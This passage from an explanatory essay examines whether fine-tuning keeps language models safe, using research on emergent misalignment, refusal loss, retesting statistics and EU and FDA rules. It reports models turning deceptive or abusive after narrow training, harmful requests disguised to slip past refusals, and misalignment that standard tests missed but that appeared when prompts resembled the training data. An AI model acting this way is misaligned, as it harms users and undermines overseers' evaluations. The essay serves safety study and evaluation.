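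Later experiments confirm that bad answers matter more than the topic. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to produce broad misbehavior. For 12 of these, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and discrimination, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehavior. This is further evidence that fine-tuning can be harmless, though the researchers trained each model only once and used gentle LoRA settings. But they also cite earlier reports of broad misbehavior after training on examples that look innocuous individually, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

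One explanation is that the base model already learned to imitate bad characters, and narrow training makes one of them the default. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern in the model's activations that is common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards, which also suggests that the effect builds on something already in the model.

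The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, most of the models' apparent rapid recovery after a little training on good examples disappeared. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways, so a single rate can't show whether a model has become deceptive or merely abusive.

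### Protections and their costs

Chen, Shen and colleagues, in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025), argue that gains in capability from fine-tuning inevitably reduce safety to some degree. Kim and colleagues blame poor training settings for much of the loss of safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with several protections and tested it on plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and complicated harmless ones. All figures are percentages.

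| Training | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, disguised | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary settings | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| better settings | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7 | 44.4 | 73.3 |
| updates checked against safety data | 0.6 | 43.9 | 67.6 |
| averaged weights | 2.5 | 37.3 | 80.0 |

The better settings use smaller or smoother updates, such as a lower learning rate or larger batches. They removed most of the harm on plain requests, but finding them took trial and error, and the model did worse on harmless requests. Checking updates against safety data, so that no step makes the model worse at refusing, worked best on plain requests but hurt performance on harmless ones the most. No method came close to solving disguised requests.

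Averaging looks almost free, but the published formula doesn't explain why it works so well. It keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights after update $t$. Kim and colleagues report their best balance at $\eta = 0.25$. With that value, the average lags behind the latest weights by only a third of an update, so the two should be nearly identical. Either the program does something different from the formula, or the benefit comes from another part of the setup. The result needs an independent replication before developers rely on it.

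Mixing safety examples into the training data only partly prevents the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original 5.5%. Kim and colleagues had more success, reducing the rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.8%, though the model's score for following instructions slipped from 4.46 to 4.30 out of 10.

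Adding the wrong safety data can make a model refuse even fewer harmful requests. Paramkusham added responses that people had preferred in a well-known dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness to the healthcare training data. Most of these were helpful answers, not refusals. The share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B didn't refuse was 45 percentage points higher than after healthcare training alone. Training on the same kind of data without any medical examples raised the share from 1.5% to 24.5%.

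Repairing the model afterwards may reduce performance less. When Guo and colleagues restored refusals by training on small sets of safety examples, benchmark scores mostly stayed stable, though accuracy on BoolQ fell by 10.6 points in one case. But those benchmarks don't measure whether the repaired model also refuses harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of training on refusals.

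### Testing the model again

Since the outcome depends on the model, the data and the settings, a developer has to test each fine-tuned model. A careless test can give a very wrong result. Paramkusham's first count of refusals, which relied on searching for phrases such as "I can't", indicated that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests after training on legal data. The search had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, and the corrected figure was 10.2%.

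Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples, among other things. In the most extreme case, the same model complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Paramkusham's attempts to protect Gemma during financial training gave rates of 2%, 15% and 70% with three seeds, so a developer who ran only the first would have concluded that the protection worked.

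Repeated runs multiply the cost, though it can be modest for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on their Alpaca subset, so five runs would cost about $87, plus the cost of testing each model on 440 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards, which customers can't inspect, during or after fine-tuning.

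A developer should also read some of the answers. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one fine-tuned Llama model produced a harmless sentence about the economy, and the automatic judge counted it as compliance. It is more dangerous when a test misses harmful behavior. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which protections against emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data.

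## What treating fine-tuning as a safe change would require

Repeating every test after each round of fine-tuning costs time and money, so developers have good reason to reuse the results they already have. The usual argument for doing so is short:

1. Fine-tuning changes little in the model.
2. The model's benchmark scores are the same as before.
3. So the earlier evidence about its safety and reliability still applies.

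Treating fine-tuning as a safe change requires assuming that a small change to the weights causes only a small change in behavior, and that benchmarks would reveal any change that matters. Both assumptions can fail. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA on 5,000 examples, it stopped refusing many requests, but its MMLU score fell only slightly. In *SafeGene* (2026), models from five families reached 90% accuracy on their new tasks after fine-tuning, but the average success rate of attacks on their safety training rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

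Some evidence from before fine-tuning still applies afterward. Du and colleagues' probe for true statements about cities worked as well in Llama's instruct version as in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction did not work as well in the instruct version. A developer therefore needs a separate reason for reusing each earlier result, because unchanged scores on geography questions are no reason to expect unchanged refusals.

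### Three meanings of "safe"

In the study by De Marez and colleagues, instruction tuning made answers harder to flip on average, but it made some of the small models much easier to mislead. The tuning was therefore safe if "safe" means harmless on average, but that standard is not enough for a developer who uses one of the models that became easier to mislead.

A stricter meaning of "safe" is that the tuned model is no worse on any important measure. The developer should list those measures before testing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring capability alongside safety. One reason is that a model too damaged to write coherent text will give few harmful answers. The developer also has to say how large a decline is acceptable, because no test can rule out a very small one.

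In the most demanding sense, fine-tuning is a safe change only if the developer can predict its effects from the model, the data and the settings before training starts. Only such prediction would make retesting unnecessary, and nobody can do it yet. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research center, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues considered whether a provider could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behavior. They know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon.

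### Fifty answers lost and fifty gained

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but not the same 800.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 750 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy is 80% both times because the 50 losses and 50 gains cancel.

A paired test compares the two versions question by question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted one such test, McNemar's, to detect damage from methods that make models cheaper to run. It ignores the 900 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the new version is neither better nor worse overall, each of the other 100 is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 50 losses is then

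$$p = \sum_{k=50}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.54,$$

so the test gives no sign of a net decline. With 60 losses and 40 gains, $p$ would be 0.028, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline. Comparing the two accuracies, 80% and 78%, as if they came from separate sets of questions would give about 0.14 and probably miss it.

Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. If $f$ is the share of questions whose result changed and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error when there is no net change is

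$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1000}} = 0.01,$$

or 1 percentage point. Treating the two scores as independent would give 1.8 points.

Some changed results are only noise. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the results changed, and switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors cause these changes. A developer can measure this background rate by rerunning the original model. A rate of 10% would be well above it, but wouldn't by itself show that the model had become worse. One compressed version of Llama changed 8.7% of the results with no loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, which was clearly a real decline according to the paired test on about 25,000 questions.

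Fine-tuning can leave overall accuracy unchanged and still cause serious harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions concern drug doses, and the fine-tuned model lost 30 of those and gained 5. Its accuracy on doses has fallen by 25 points, and the paired test on that group gives a $p$ of about 0.00001. The developer has to choose such groups beforehand or correct for having searched through many. Kübler and colleagues make this correction by taking the task with the strongest evidence of decline and simulating how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong in at least one task.

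### When no test fails

Safety tests often look for rare failures, and a test that finds none doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

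The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A developer needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to roughly $4.7/n$.

Fraser and colleagues tested each model on 440 harmful requests. A model that refused all of them could still have a failure rate of almost 0.7%. At that rate, 10,000 such requests a day would produce nearly 70 harmful answers.

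The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the ones the model will receive. People who want harmful answers keep rewording their requests until one works, so their success rate may be much higher. And the limit applies only to the model tested. When Paramkusham tried to protect Gemma during fine-tuning, refusals varied so much across three random seeds that thousands of trials on one model would have shown little about the other two.

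### Testing for "no worse than a stated amount"

Finding no significant decline is weak evidence of safety, because a small test will usually find none. With only 100 questions, 5 losses and 5 gains, a true decline of 5 points would still be plausible. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem by reversing the burden of proof. The developer states the largest acceptable decline, $\delta$, and assumes that the real decline is at least that large until the data rule it out. The model passes if

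$$\hat{d} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} < \delta,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the observed decline and 1.645 gives 95% confidence. This simple version works when $\hat{d}$ is small.

In the example with 50 losses and 50 gains, the left side is 1.6 points. The model would pass if the developer had decided to tolerate a decline of 2 points, but not if the limit was 1 point. Failing would only mean that 1,000 questions are too few to rule out a 1-point decline. If fine-tuning still changed 10% of the results but the true accuracy stayed the same, the developer would need about 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of passing with the 1-point limit.

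Requiring a pass on every important measure makes the standard much harder to meet. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. To compensate, the developer can use larger tests or accept larger declines on the less important measures. Someone has to choose $\delta$ and justify it, because statistics can't determine how many additional wrong drug doses are acceptable.

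### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

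Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as companies use more computation to modify models.

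The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Commission doesn't address whether a company's smaller rounds of training count together toward the one-third mark. The criterion also doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another of the firm's analyses, explains that the Commission treats any fine-tuning by that provider as part of the same model's life cycle, however much computation it takes.

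Separate rules cover AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Pacchiardi and colleagues, quoting the Act, define as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This comes closer to judging changes by their effects, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

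### Planned changes to medical software

A significant change to software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device normally needs a new submission to the agency. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan in which it lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

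In slides about devices in general, the FDA lists acceptance criteria, fixed in advance, as part of a plan. A manufacturer could, for example, use a non-inferiority test, promising that a retrained model's tumor detection rate will be no more than one percentage point below the authorized version's. In the December 2024 version of its guidance on AI devices, the FDA also asks for test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

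Under this approach, the manufacturer commits to which results would be acceptable and tests each new version, but doesn't have to predict what retraining will do. A chatbot is harder to cover than a tumor detector because no short list of criteria describes everything it might say. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, noting that they may carry unique risks. The paper, a consultation that creates no new rules, drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists.

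### What developers have promised

Some leading developers have published their own conditions for retesting a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment after an improvement equivalent to quadrupling the training computation, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Unlike the Commission's criterion, the six-month condition explicitly counts small changes together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed allowing customers to fine-tune a model among the changes that could make an earlier safety report inapplicable.

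Both policies concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They contain no promise to check whether an update has made a model worse calibrated or easier to talk out of a correct answer. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

### Computation as a stand-in for changed behavior

Computation is a practical legal criterion because a company can estimate it before training and regulators don't have to agree on a set of tests. The Commission made the threshold relative because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. For ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, one third of the original computation therefore means about one third as much data as the original training used.

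Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 5 trillion. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 examples to remove most of the 8B model's refusals. Even at 1,000 tokens per example and ten passes through the data, that would be a million tokens, or one five-millionth of the threshold. A developer would therefore be badly wrong to treat staying below the threshold as a sign of safety. The Commission set it to decide who takes on a provider's duties, and doesn't claim that smaller modifications leave behavior unchanged.

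Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the harm doesn't reliably grow with the amount of training. In Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples did no more harm than 100, and Kim and colleagues' 50,000 examples from a different dataset did almost none. Paramkusham's three runs differed only in their random seed, so nobody could have told them apart by the amount of computation or data.

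Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, which helps explain these results. Heavy computation may therefore be a reasonable sign that a model has learned something new, but light computation is poor evidence that it has kept its existing skills. They conclude that experiments need to validate any such proxy separately for each common method of modification. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid legal test for substantial modifications, with computation as only one part.

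The alternative is to measure behavior directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One gives each version a score for several broad capabilities and adds up the absolute differences. The other compares answers to individual questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, the corrected agreement is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

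where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both versions are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. In the example with 50 losses and 50 gains, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so $\kappa$ is 0.69. With five losses and five gains it would be 0.97.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores for deciding whether a model is legally new, because those scores depend less on the choice of questions. But the scores are not enough to decide whether old safety evidence still applies, because a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may have the same capabilities as before. They recognize that tendencies can change while capabilities don't, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave this to future work.

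### The risks of not tuning

A base model is rarely a safer product than the instruct model made from it, because base models answer requests unreliably and usually lack trained refusals. Rejecting instruction tuning because it can harm calibration would mean giving up much larger benefits.

The decision is less clear-cut when a hospital or law firm considers fine-tuning an instruct model further, since it could keep using the model as it is. But the existing model has faults too, and fine-tuning can correct some of them. For example, Xie, Liu and Yao's supervised tuning removed most of an instruct model's calibration error. Requiring every update to pass a long list of tests first would leave known faults uncorrected for longer.

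Treating fine-tuning as a safe change would require comparing the model before and after fine-tuning in the setting where people will use it. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's error rate on drug doses from 4% to 2% but raises its rate of harmful answers to malicious requests from 0.3% to 1%. The fine-tuned version is probably safer in a tool that only a hospital's pharmacists can open, but it may well be more dangerous in a public chatbot that receives thousands of malicious requests a day.
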